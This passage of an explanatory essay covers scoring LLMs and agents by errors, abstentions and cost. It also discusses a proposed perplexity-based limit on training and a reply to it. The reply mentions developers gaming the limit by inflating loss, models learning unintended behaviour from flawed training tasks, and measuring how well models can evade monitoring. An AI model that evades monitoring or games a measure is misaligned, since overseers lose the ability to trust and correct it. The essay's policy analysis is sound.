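Another objection is that no single penalty suits every task. The Decision Score averages over all thresholds to address this, but that also makes an assumption about users, because it gives a 10% threshold as much weight as a 90% one. A hospital would care only about high thresholds. Separate results for medicine, law and casual questions would be more useful, as long as each category had enough questions to tell the models apart.

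A score based only on right answers, wrong answers and abstentions is harder to defend for agents, because an agent that isn't sure can search for the answer or ask the user what they meant, and neither is really an abstention.

The money total handles this better. A search adds to the charge and the delay, and a clarifying question takes up the user's time. If a user who earns $30 an hour takes 20 seconds to reply, the question costs about 17 cents. If the reply raises the agent's chance of being right from 60% to 95% and an error costs $5, the question saves $1.75 on average. To measure this, the test has to have another model play the user, let the agent finish the job, and score the outcome.

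Abstaining early can save time as well as money. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) reports that cost fell by 7% and delay by 6% on MMLU when the smaller of two Llama models could abstain without first passing the question to the larger one.

### Would a new headline measure redirect training?

A recent argument between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that at least one developer expects it to. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits that they won't cross until they are better at monitoring AI behaviour. Companies would want to stay below a limit rather than climb a leaderboard, but relying on one measure creates a similar problem.

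Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

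The other two drawbacks are ways companies could respond to the limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), explains that companies could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", because models can learn unintended behavior from flawed training tasks.

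Kaplan wants companies to track other things alongside the loss, including how capable the finished model is and how well it can evade monitoring. The same reasoning supports showing errors, abstentions, cost and consistency together, because it would be harder for a developer to improve one by making another worse without anyone noticing. But Kaplan is predicting how companies would react to a limit that doesn't exist yet, and he works for one of the companies it would apply to.
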